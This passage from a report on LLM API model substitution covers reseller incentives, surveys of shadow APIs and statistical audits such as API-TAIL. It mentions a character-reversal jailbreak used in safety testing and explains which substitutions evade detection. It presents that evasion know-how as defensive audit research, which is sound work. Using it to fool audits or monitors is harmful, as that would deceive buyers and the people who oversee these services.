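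| 25% | $500 | 1.00 | $500 | −$500 |
| 100% | $2,000 | 1.00 | $2,000 | +$1,000 |

As a provider substitutes on a larger share of requests, the loss needed to deter it first falls and then rises. It falls between 5 and 10 percent because the chance of detection grows faster than the saving, and it rises later because the saving keeps growing after detection has become certain. A fixed loss of $300 would deter substitution on 10 percent of requests, but not on 5 or 25 percent. A fixed loss of $1,000 would deter substitution on 25 percent of requests, but not on all of them.

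Full substitution is already certain to be detected, so the buyer can deter it with more frequent audits but not with a more sensitive one. More frequent audits reduce Q, the number of requests that the provider handles before an audit. If the buyer audits after every 100,000 requests, full substitution saves the provider only $200 before it is detected, and a loss of a little over $200 is enough to deter it. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing on the auditor's own chip. A penalty that grows with the number of substituted requests would also help.

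These calculations assume that an audit takes place. If buyers audit only one provider in ten, every loss in the fourth column must be ten times larger. Penalties can also fall on honest providers, because the audit in this test wrongly flagged them up to 0.3 percent of the time. An honest provider facing a $2,000 penalty would therefore expect to lose up to $6 per audit.

Some substitutes are harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, the detection rates for short replies were 9, 33 and 73 percent. At the same saving, the losses needed to deter the swap would be about $1,110, $610 and $680. But a host would have little reason to make this swap, because the two releases have the same number of weights and should cost about the same to run.

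### How much can a provider save?

The saving per request varies far more than the chance of detection. Consider a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. With the rates per million tokens in Anthropic's *Pricing*, it costs:

| Model | Input rate | Output rate | Price of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 2.8 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 1.4 cents |
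| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 0.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.035 cents |

A reseller that sells Fable and buys Opus saves 1.4 cents, and one that buys Haiku saves almost 2.8 cents. OpenAI's price range is similar, with GPT-6 Astra listed at a hundred times the price of GPT-6 Luna. But older models are not always cheaper. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1 did, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so a reseller that charged the 5.2 price and secretly served 5.1 would lose money.

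When the developer itself substitutes a cheaper model, it saves the difference in running costs, which outsiders do not know. The gap in list prices is probably an upper limit on that saving, because developers are likely to earn more per request on their most expensive models.

Hosts save much less by quantizing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the cost of running Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, at eight and at four bits per number. Going from eight bits to four lowers the cost on Nvidia's B200 chip from 18 to 11 cents per million tokens (*Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B200 · Precision comparison*). On the B300, the cost falls from 34 to 14 cents at one speed and from 64 to 28 cents at a faster one (*Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B300 · Precision comparison*). For a request of 1,500 tokens, the saving is between 0.01 and 0.05 cents.

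A host can save more by running a smaller model. AnotherWrapper's price-comparison page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 vs Qwen3.8-27B* lists the large DeepSeek model at $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens, and the much smaller Qwen model at $0.45 and $3.20. The sample request would cost 0.33 cents with DeepSeek and about 0.2 cents with Qwen, a difference of a little over 0.1 cents.

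A realistic range for s is therefore about 0.01 to 2.8 cents for a request of this size, or $100 to $28,000 if the host substitutes on all of a million requests. The worked example's 0.2 cents is within this range but too high for the audited model, Gemma-4-31B-it, which is only slightly larger than Qwen3.8-27B, where 0.2 cents is the price of the whole request. A host that swapped such small models would save less, so a smaller loss would deter it.

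Quantization saves little per request, but the audit in the example is poorly suited to catching it. Mei and colleagues counted some lower-precision versions of a model as honest, and hosts that openly used four-bit weights nearly always passed when replies were short. If the chance of detection is 1 percent, it takes a loss of $10,000 to deter a host from quantizing to save $100.

### What changes the temptation

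A shortage of chips makes substitution more profitable. A host with idle chips saves only on running costs when it quantizes, but one whose chips are all busy can serve customers it would otherwise turn away. In the SemiAnalysis figures for the B300, one chip produces 1,847 tokens per second at eight bits and 4,547 at four. At a price of $1 per million tokens, a fully used chip would earn $6.65 an hour at eight bits and $16.37 at four, a gain of $9.72. With no customers waiting, serving the original 6.65 million tokens an hour at four bits would save only $1.33.

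Providers can also deal with shortages honestly, by charging less for work that can wait. OpenAI discounts some models' token rates by 30 percent for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window, and by 40 percent for an eight-hour window. Buyers can check this bargain easily because they can see when the answer arrives.

Flat-rate subscriptions add to the temptation to substitute a cheaper model. Heavy users cost more to serve but pay no more, whereas under per-token billing each additional request at least brings in revenue. The cheaper model saves the provider money on every request, and a flat-fee bill has no model-specific charge that a buyer could dispute.

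Price competition works in a similar way. TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, another comparison page, estimates that 15 hosts of one model would charge from $91 to $833 for the same monthly workload. A low price may come from efficient servers, a thin margin or a secretly reduced model, and the buyer cannot tell which. A host that cheats can undercut honest rivals, who must then accept a smaller margin, lose customers or cheat as well.

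Paying more may not help either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 endpoints, each a particular model sold by one of three unofficial resellers. It found no statistical link between a reseller's price, relative to the official one, and the loss of accuracy. With so few endpoints, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, but nothing in its data supports treating a high price as a guarantee.

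Expected future profit discourages cheating because it is usually the main part of L, what the host loses if caught. Suppose a host earns 0.1 cents on each honest request, and a buyer who sends a million requests a month would stay for six more months. The host risks $6,000 by cheating, three times the $2,000 that a month of full substitution saves in the worked example. If competition cuts its margin to 0.01 cents, it risks only $600, which is still enough to deter every partial substitution in the table, but not full substitution. Competition therefore encourages cheating partly by reducing the profit from honest business. A host that expects to close soon has even less future profit to lose.

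### Developers, hosts and resellers compared

Developers can save a lot per request by substituting a cheaper model, and outsiders are unlikely to catch them, because the audit in the worked example needs a copy of the weights. But a well-known developer that does this risks its business with all its customers. It also has legal ways to cut costs, such as releasing a cheaper model or openly routing some requests elsewhere.

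Hosts of open-weight models save less by substituting, and anyone with the hardware to run the model can audit them. But their margins are thin, so they have little future profit to protect. Of the 37 host endpoints that Mei and colleagues listed for two models, 15 advertised eight-bit weights, eight four-bit and four 16-bit, while ten gave no precision. A host that states no precision can quantize without contradicting its offer, so a buyer who cares about precision should choose a host that specifies it.

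Resellers of closed models have the strongest incentive to substitute, because they can keep the whole gap between two list prices. One reseller in the study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues sold GPT-5 at the official price, but the answers it served matched those of GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion weights. The match is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. On a mathematics test, GPT-5 from the two resellers whose answers matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official version, a much smaller drop than one would expect from so small a model.

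Resellers differ widely in how much they stand to lose if caught. An established company has a name to protect. But individuals who did not disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 unofficial services that the study identified, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing. An anonymous seller can shut down after a scandal and return under another name. Buyers could in principle catch such a seller by sending the same questions to the developer's own API, but many use these services because the developer does not sell access in their country.

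## How often do buyers get a different model from the one they asked for?

Nobody knows the rate for the market as a whole, because nobody has drawn a random sample of sellers. Researchers have bought access from sellers they chose and compared the answers with those from a trusted source. Depending on the survey, they found mismatches at between about 1 percent and almost half of endpoints. The surveys covered different sellers and used different definitions of a mismatch.

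### Unofficial resellers

The most detailed study, *Real Money, Fake Models*, examines "shadow APIs", which Zhang and colleagues define as services that resell closed models on their own accounts without documenting where the answers come from. Some sell in countries where the developer does not. The definition excludes OpenRouter because it discloses its routing.

The researchers first looked for such services in the public code of 2,113 papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Ninety-two of these projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other public code for the same web addresses and ended up with 17 services, which 187 papers had used.

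They tested three of the 17 between September and December 2025. They call them A, E and H, and chose them for their popularity, availability and range of models. Eight models at each service made 24 endpoints. To check identity, they used a fingerprinting program, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the model in a reference collection whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model:

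| Model sold | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |

At three more endpoints, the name matched but the answers were much further from the reference than the official API's answers were.

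Sellers seem to have saved money on only some of the 11 endpoints. Four endpoints matched small open-weight models, and two seem to have served DeepSeek's reasoning model without its reasoning. But another four matched a larger or newer model from the same developer. Serving GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini would normally lose money, so the fingerprint may have been wrong or the service careless. A high price could also explain some of these matches, since Service A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and could have afforded to serve the newer model.

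Chance alone cannot explain 11 mismatches. The researchers also ran the program on six endpoints of their own, and it wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 percent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average. But real resellers may be harder to judge, because they can add instructions or change settings. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that changed settings were enough to make some models fail their test. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' hidden prompts can make text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers.

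Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the largest losses of accuracy, even though it matched its own fingerprint at all three services. On a set of US medical licensing questions, it scored 84 percent through Google's API but about 37 percent through each service. On a test of legal reasoning, the gap was 40 to 43 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning cut back or turned off. The three services also agreed with the official medical answers almost equally often, on 49.57 to 49.65 percent of questions. A shared supplier would explain this, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

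Conversely, a different model can score about as well as the advertised one on some tests. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini, on its own. It scored 43 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 45 percent for the official GPT-4o-mini, so a buyer who tried only those questions would hardly notice the swap. On competition mathematics, it scored 3 percent, against 14 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

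Researchers who use these services may also draw wrong conclusions about safety. When Zhang and colleagues tried to trick Gemini 2.5 Flash into harmful answers by reversing the characters in a request, the official model's answers scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Answers from the three services scored 0.67 or 0.68, so someone testing through a shadow API would have judged Google's model safer than it was.

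Zhang and colleagues do not extend these results to the 14 services they did not test. They do not treat a match with another model, or a pass, as proof. They use "deceptive model claim" to mean that a service sold one model while the evidence pointed to another, whether or not the operator meant to deceive anyone.

### Wider surveys of resellers

Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise models by features of their answers, such as the number of reasoning steps and the use of mathematical notation. They collected 275 answers per model from each of ten gateways. For the four models in their main results, the classifier attributed 96 to 98 percent of the official API's answers to the right model. For only four of the 31 combinations of gateway and model did it attribute at least 95 percent of answers to the requested model. The share was below 60 percent for six combinations, and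 it was 13 percent for GPT-5 at one gateway.

A gateway that scores 90 percent may send a tenth of its requests to another model, or it may add a prompt that changes the style of some answers, so these percentages are not substitution rates. A score of 13 percent is harder to explain by a change in style. The researchers also held 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference and later changed it. Official GPT-4o passed the final memory check in all five conversations, but the model that one gateway served as GPT-4o passed in only two. That gateway may have dropped the earlier turns or switched models.

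Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models at 20 resellers. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, they chose 25 questions each that the model could usually answer and cheaper models usually could not. They then asked the resellers and the official APIs each question five times. The researchers flagged nine resellers because their accuracy differed too much from that of the official APIs. These included seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official prices and two of the ten that did not. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

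The flags cover very different cases. The worst reseller answered 41 percent of the Opus questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them. Another was flagged for scoring about 6 percentage points below the official Astra. Hidden instructions could also explain some of the larger gaps. In an early trial, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing.

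Results also changed within weeks. The researchers repeated 35 of their 36 comparisons 11 to 18 days later. Nine comparisons were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. At one reseller, an 18-point deficit on Astra shrank to 1 point. At another, which charged the official price and had passed the first time, Astra fell 25 points behind. Some of its answers said the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were right. Part of its traffic was probably reaching an older model. A buyer therefore cannot rely on a single audit for long, whether the reseller passed or failed.

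A reseller that passes the test may also still be substituting another model for some requests. Wu and colleagues simulated such resellers by mixing official answers with those of the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test caught only 4 percent of the simulated resellers that used Luna for a quarter of Astra requests.

*Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), a brief by the reseller BazaarLink, reports much lower figures. In two weeks of April 2026, BazaarLink found signs of substitution at 10 of 171 endpoints. Of the 149 endpoints it tested often enough to check for recurrence, 2 showed signs repeatedly. As a reseller, BazaarLink has a commercial interest in what buyers believe about the market. It also averaged fewer than four test runs per endpoint, so it could easily have missed resellers that substitute only occasionally.

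### The right model at the wrong effort

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, tested whether resellers honour the effort setting by sending each problem twice, once at the effort they had paid for and once at a lower effort. If a reseller honours the setting, the higher-effort request should get the better answer more often. If it treats both requests alike, they should each get the better answer equally often.

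They ran 89 audits at seven resellers, each covering one model at one reseller, and 69 passed. Of the 20 that failed, nine had both sets of answers closer to what low effort should produce, and 11 had both closer to what high effort should produce. Six resellers failed at least one audit, while the seventh passed all 20 of its own.

Four of the nine downgrades were severe, with almost every answer wrong and returned within two or three seconds, as if the model had not reasoned at all. Upgrades raise the bill for buyers who pay per token. At one reseller that upgraded requests, a low-effort request cost about five times as much as at a reseller that honoured the setting.

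Some of these failures may be false alarms. On a connection that left requests unmodified, the advantage of high over low effort for Gemini 3 Flash varied between 7 and 26 percentage points across four dates. If the advantage is small on the day of the audit, an honest reseller may reach the limit on test questions before passing. In the researchers' controlled trials, however, every honest service passed. The survey also leaves out some of the most expensive models. It omits GPT-6 Astra because low effort did as well as high effort on the test problems, and Claude Fable 5.2 because an audit would have cost more than $10.

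### Hosts of open-weight models

In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin surveyed hosts of Meta's Llama models, using a test that checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The test is still in use, but the models and many of the hosts' offers have since changed.

*API-TAIL* gives a more recent picture, from 37 endpoints on OpenRouter. Judging by documentation and a short trial, the researchers classed 26 of them as ordinary honest hosts. They then simulated thousands of audits of 200 answers each, and none of the 26 failed more than 7 percent of the time. The same audit nearly always catches a host that answers a tenth of its requests with a model from another family, so these 26 were probably not doing that. They could still have made smaller changes, such as serving the previous release of the same model.

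Departures from the requested settings were more common. Six endpoints appeared to ignore the temperature the buyer set, which is also a form of substitution. Two endpoints belonged to hosts that state in their documentation that they add their own prompt. One of these endpoints failed 99 percent of audits with long answers, so an auditor who had not read the documentation might have accused the host of swapping the model.

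*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a system that monitored 189 endpoints for changes by sending each the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities of the possible next tokens. It detected 37 abrupt changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. When the researchers asked companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

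*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) covers 53 low-priced endpoints over 23 days and reports eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, though the methods differ too much for a close comparison. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Two others involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected the same month, and the hosts of those endpoints may have made a similar swap.

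These monitors cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software. They also miss a host that has substituted from the first day.

### Developers and accidents

With closed models, outsiders can only look for changes in the developer's own API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints and one across 14 xAI endpoints. The clearest evidence that a developer's customers received something other than what they ordered is a developer's admission that accidents had caused this.

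In September 2025, Anthropic confirmed that three faults had degraded Claude's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice them.

According to the company's status notice, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), one fault affected "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with a greater impact from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later said the second fault had also affected Claude Opus 3 (*Model output quality*, 2025). The routing fault peaked during one hour on August 31, when it affected 16 percent of Sonnet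 4 requests, according to the news aggregator Briefly (*Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*).

A fault like this looks much like partial substitution from the outside, because the model name in the response stays the same, most answers are normal, and the share of bad ones rises and falls. An auditor who flagged Sonnet 4 that August would have been right that something had changed but had no evidence of cheating.

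### Switches that the seller announces

A test can also flag a change that the seller has announced. Together AI's changelog said that it was redirecting requests for the Mistral model, but a customer who did not read it would have received another model under the old name.

DeepSeek used its changelog, a banner and an email to warn customers that it planned to answer V4 Pro requests with V4.1 Flash, according to a critical blog post, The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). Flash cost about a third as much as V4 Pro for output and less than a quarter as much for input, and DeepSeek said it performed better.

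Some developers objected anyway. One said that a company that had validated its workflow on V4 Pro might not want to start testing Flash in production. Another ran education software and had to repeat its content-safety review whenever the underlying model changed. DeepSeek had told these customers which model they would get, but until it dropped the plan, they had no way to keep the one they had ordered. Anthropic's fallback for blocked requests avoids this problem because it is optional.

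### Are user complaints evidence?

Users complained about Claude's answers before Anthropic confirmed the faults, so complaints can be right. But people will also complain when nothing has changed. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a model 20 questions a day, and it answers 10 percent of them badly. The average user gets two bad answers a day, but by chance about 4,300 users will get five or more. Some of them will conclude that the model has got worse and post about it, while users who had an ordinary day have no reason to post.

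A user who correctly notices worse answers can rarely tell whether the provider is saving money, has a faulty server or has changed a hidden prompt. According to Briefly, heavy demand caused none of the three faults in the Anthropic case. Complaints are more useful when users have kept their prompts, settings and earlier answers, because someone else can then repeat the requests and compare the results.

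### From flagged endpoints to the whole market

Resellers have the worst record in these surveys, but the researchers deliberately looked for services likely to have problems. Zhang and colleagues studied only resellers with undocumented sources. Wu and colleagues enlarged their sample after a pilot study of low-price services. They also left out resellers that required cryptocurrency, a large deposit or a language other than English, and sent every request from the United States. The rate could be higher or lower among other resellers or for buyers in other countries.

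The surveys also count endpoints or services, not purchases. A reseller with a dozen customers counts as much as one with a million, so 11 mismatches at 24 endpoints do not mean that buyers received the wrong model 46 percent of the time. To estimate how often they did, researchers would need to know each seller's traffic and the share of it that goes to another model.

Establishing intent is even harder. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons for replacing a model. The case for deliberate fraud is strongest for the full-price GPT-5 endpoint whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B. Even there, proving fraud would require the reseller's routing rules or its suppliers' invoices, which none of these researchers could see.

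## Can substitution be detected from the answers alone?

An auditor who has only a provider's answers can use a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, and the auditor rejects it only if an honest provider would rarely have given such answers. The test's false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest provider, and its power is the chance that it flags a dishonest one. Demanding stronger evidence lowers both, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't make a test useful.

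Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the null hypothesis as an equation:

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

This means the provider gives each possible answer y with the same probability as the advertised model would. But the advertised model's probabilities depend on how it is hosted. Hosts choose their own temperature, cut-offs for unlikely tokens, repetition penalties, hidden prompts and serving software, and often do not document these choices. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) runs five open-weight models on five serving engines with everything else held fixed, and finds that changing the engine alone can change the output.

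*API-TAIL* therefore uses a broader null hypothesis, called a composite null, under which a provider is honest if at least one legitimate configuration of the advertised model could have produced its answers. This protects honest providers with unusual settings, but it makes cheating harder to prove because the auditor has to rule out every legitimate configuration.

### Names and benchmark scores

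Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models 500 times each who they were and who had developed them. The models typically gave a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or numerical precision, they answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time. Asking these questions would therefore not reveal that a host had served a smaller or quantized model from the same family. A hidden prompt that told other models they were Llama made their answers much less accurate, although some Mistral answers contradicted the prompt.

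Benchmark scores measure ability, and a cheaper configuration may preserve most of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Cai and colleagues measured 78.17 percent for Llama-3-70B and 77.84 percent for an eight-bit version. With independently drawn questions, an auditor would need about 126,000 answers from each version for this gap to reach twice its standard error, but the whole test has only 14,042 questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the eight-bit version scored higher than the original. A provider that does not disclose its sampling temperature can also blame a low score on that setting.

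Gao, Liang and Guestrin note in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that benchmark audits usually make the model pick its most likely token every time and give short answers. Most people use sampled answers, often long ones, so a model could pass such an audit and still behave differently in ordinary use.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues proposed comparing two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the provider and one from a trusted copy of the model. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions where the tokens match. For example, "The river rises in Wales" and "The river begins in Wales" match at four of five words.

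The test then compares average matches within and between the piles:

distance = (average within pile 1) + (average within pile 2) − 2 × (average between piles)

If answers within each pile match at six positions on average and answers from different piles match at four, the distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. If both piles come from the same model with the same settings, the distance is zero on average. To find out whether 4 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the piles many times and recalculates the distance each time. The provider fails the test if the original distance is larger than about 95 percent of the shuffled distances.

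The researchers tried this with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages, using an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. The test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than $1 each. Some flagged endpoints gave answers that were further from those of Meta's weights than a different model's answers would have been. Even a distance that large does not identify the cause, because wrongly implemented sampling settings could also produce it.

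*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmless difference can trigger a test for substitution. The two-sample test always flagged one host's version of Mistral-7B because the host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place so that they no longer matched. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the host only 21 percent of the time.

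One rank-based test needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt on a trusted copy of the advertised model, then ranks these and the provider's answer by how unlikely their tokens are under that model. An honest provider's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, an honest provider's answers should therefore be spread evenly across the rankings, while answers from another model tend to cluster.

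Zhu and colleagues averaged the power of their test across all rates of substitution from 0 to 100 percent. The average was 0.64 for a four-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B and 0.39 for a four-bit version of Gemma-2-9B. For eight-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate they had set, so the test detected those versions no better than chance.

### Log-probabilities

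Some APIs return log-probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens at each position, and they contain far more information than the sampled token alone. But they vary between identical requests, so an auditor cannot identify the model just by checking whether two sets are equal.

The monitoring system in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* deals with the fluctuation by averaging each candidate token's log-probability over repeated requests and comparing the averages with those from another API or an earlier date. In tests on small open-weight models, this reliably detected when about one weight in 1,000 had been removed, whereas the two-sample test detected the change only when half of them had been. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the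 two-sample test.

Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. A log-probability test is also sensitive to differences in chips or software, so an honest host could fail it when compared with the auditor's own copy of the model.

### Why Cai and colleagues distrusted software methods

Cai and colleagues tested most of these approaches against providers that try to save money without being noticed. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their eight-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had been about 98 percent accurate at telling different models' answers apart.

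The two-sample test also did badly when a provider mixed answers from the advertised model with answers from an eight-bit version. When only 20 percent of the answers came from the eight-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false-alarm rate. With smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent even when every answer came from the eight-bit version.

Comparing exact outputs failed too. The researchers sent 100 prompts to several providers, with every server set to always pick the most likely token, and the answers never fully matched those from their own copy of the model. Log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence, but they varied with the chip and the serving software, and many providers did not return them. A provider that recognises test traffic can also treat it differently from ordinary requests.

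The later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends hardware verification. The evidence that these methods are unreliable is strongest for quantization, because an eight-bit model often writes almost exactly like the original, which leaves little for a test to detect. Text from a different model differs more from the original's, and later researchers have found better ways to detect such a substitute when it answers only some of the requests.

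### How API-TAIL works

TokenRhythm Technologies published API-TAIL in October 2026. It starts from the premise that an honest host's unusual settings affect all of its answers, whereas partial substitution adds a few odd answers to an otherwise normal batch. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to score the provider's text, but does not generate a second answer for comparison.

The score is based on surprisal. If the advertised model gave a token the probability q, the token's surprisal is −log q, so unlikely tokens have high values. Some passages are harder to predict than others, so the auditor compares each token's surprisal, s, with the average that the model's own choices would have at that point, H. The score of a whole answer is

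z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where the sums run over its tokens and σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each point. Roughly speaking, z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is more surprising than the model's own answers would be.

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at every point the model gives token A a probability of 90 percent, B 9 percent and C 1 percent. The average surprisal is 0.36 per token and the variance is 0.62. An answer with 27 As and three Bs has a z of about −0.15, which is ordinary. An answer with 24 As, two Bs and four Cs has a z of about 3.5. This model would very rarely produce four Cs in 30 tokens, but another model might choose C often.

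A host that uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed will have high scores throughout. To correct for this, the auditor recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one at which they add up to as close to zero as possible:

T̂ = the T that minimises |z₁(T) + z₂(T) + … + z_N(T)|

All N answers in the batch share a single fitted temperature, which also accounts for part of the effect of penalties and hidden prompts. A few substituted answers hardly change it. In one test, replacing 10 percent of the answers raised the average fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57, so the substituted answers still stood out.

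The auditor then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.3 of 200 honest answers would be that high. Real honest batches can have several, so the auditor sets the limit by simulation. For each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, the auditor generates answers with the true model, simulates 2,000 honest audits and notes the count that at most 5 percent of them exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold for everyone:

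τ = the largest 95th percentile of the count over all legitimate configurations

For example, if the percentile is three with the default settings and seven with a strong repetition penalty, the auditor flags a provider only if eight or more answers have a z above 3. In the study's main tests, the thresholds were between five and eight answers out of 200. The auditor applies the most lenient threshold to every provider, including dishonest ones that use ordinary settings.

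The audit's results also depend on which configurations the researchers include. The developer of the Qwen models appears to apply a penalty of its own. When the researchers left penalties out of their list, the audit flagged the developer's endpoint 27 percent of the time in one test. With penalties included, it flagged no ordinary endpoint in that test more than 3.5 percent of the time.

### What API-TAIL caught and missed

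Of the 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, 17 served Qwen3.8-27B and nine served Gemma-4-31B-it. The audits used answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and answers of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9 percent, which is above the 5 percent target, but the method guarantees that target only for configurations on its list.

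To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the true one. The next table shows the power of a 200-request audit when the substitute answered 10 percent of the requests.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
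| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Statistical power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. This is much better than Cai and colleagues' findings would suggest, and this kind of cheating saves more money than quantization does.

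The audit's clear failure was on Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, as served by its developer. With long answers, the audit never caught this model when it gave 10 percent of the answers, even with 400 requests. When it gave a quarter of them, power was still only 0.07. The same release from another host was much easier to catch, so the developer's default settings probably made its answers look more typical of the newer model. Hosts have little to gain from this swap, but a buyer who needs a particular version cannot rely on this audit.

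Quantization also mostly goes undetected, partly because the list of legitimate configurations includes some low-precision versions. Even with long answers, one host that openly served Gemma with four-bit weights and used the requested temperature failed only 13.5 percent of audits. A buyer who has paid for 16-bit weights would need a stricter list, and the study does not measure how well a stricter list would work.

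The older two-sample and rank-based tests did worse under the same rules. When the researchers raised the tests' thresholds to tolerate every legitimate configuration, neither test detected 10 percent substitution in any of the short-answer trials. Both tests respond to any difference from the reference, so a threshold high enough to allow a change of temperature also allows a small amount of substitution. The researchers had adapted both tests themselves and gave the two-sample test fewer answers per prompt than Gao and colleagues had used. But the two-sample test also detected nothing in a separate trial with ten answers per prompt, even at a substitution rate of 25 percent.

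### Repeating the audit

When a provider substitutes rarely, one audit will often miss it. If Gemma-4-26B-A4B gives 5 percent of the short answers sold as Gemma-4-31B-it, an audit of 200 requests has a power of 0.29. An auditor could repeat it every month and flag the provider after any failure. If the audits are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.29)¹² = 0.98.

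But false alarms accumulate in the same way. An honest provider with a false-alarm rate of 0.069 would fail at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.069)¹² = 0.58.

An auditor who acted on any single failure would therefore accuse this provider more often than not.

The comparison is unusually harsh because the two rates come from different settings. The 0.069 comes from one Gemma host with long answers. With short answers, where the power was 0.29, no honest Gemma host had a rate above 0.003, and a year of audits would have at most a 3.5 percent chance of flagging such a host. But an auditor does not know in advance which honest host has settings that the audit handles badly.

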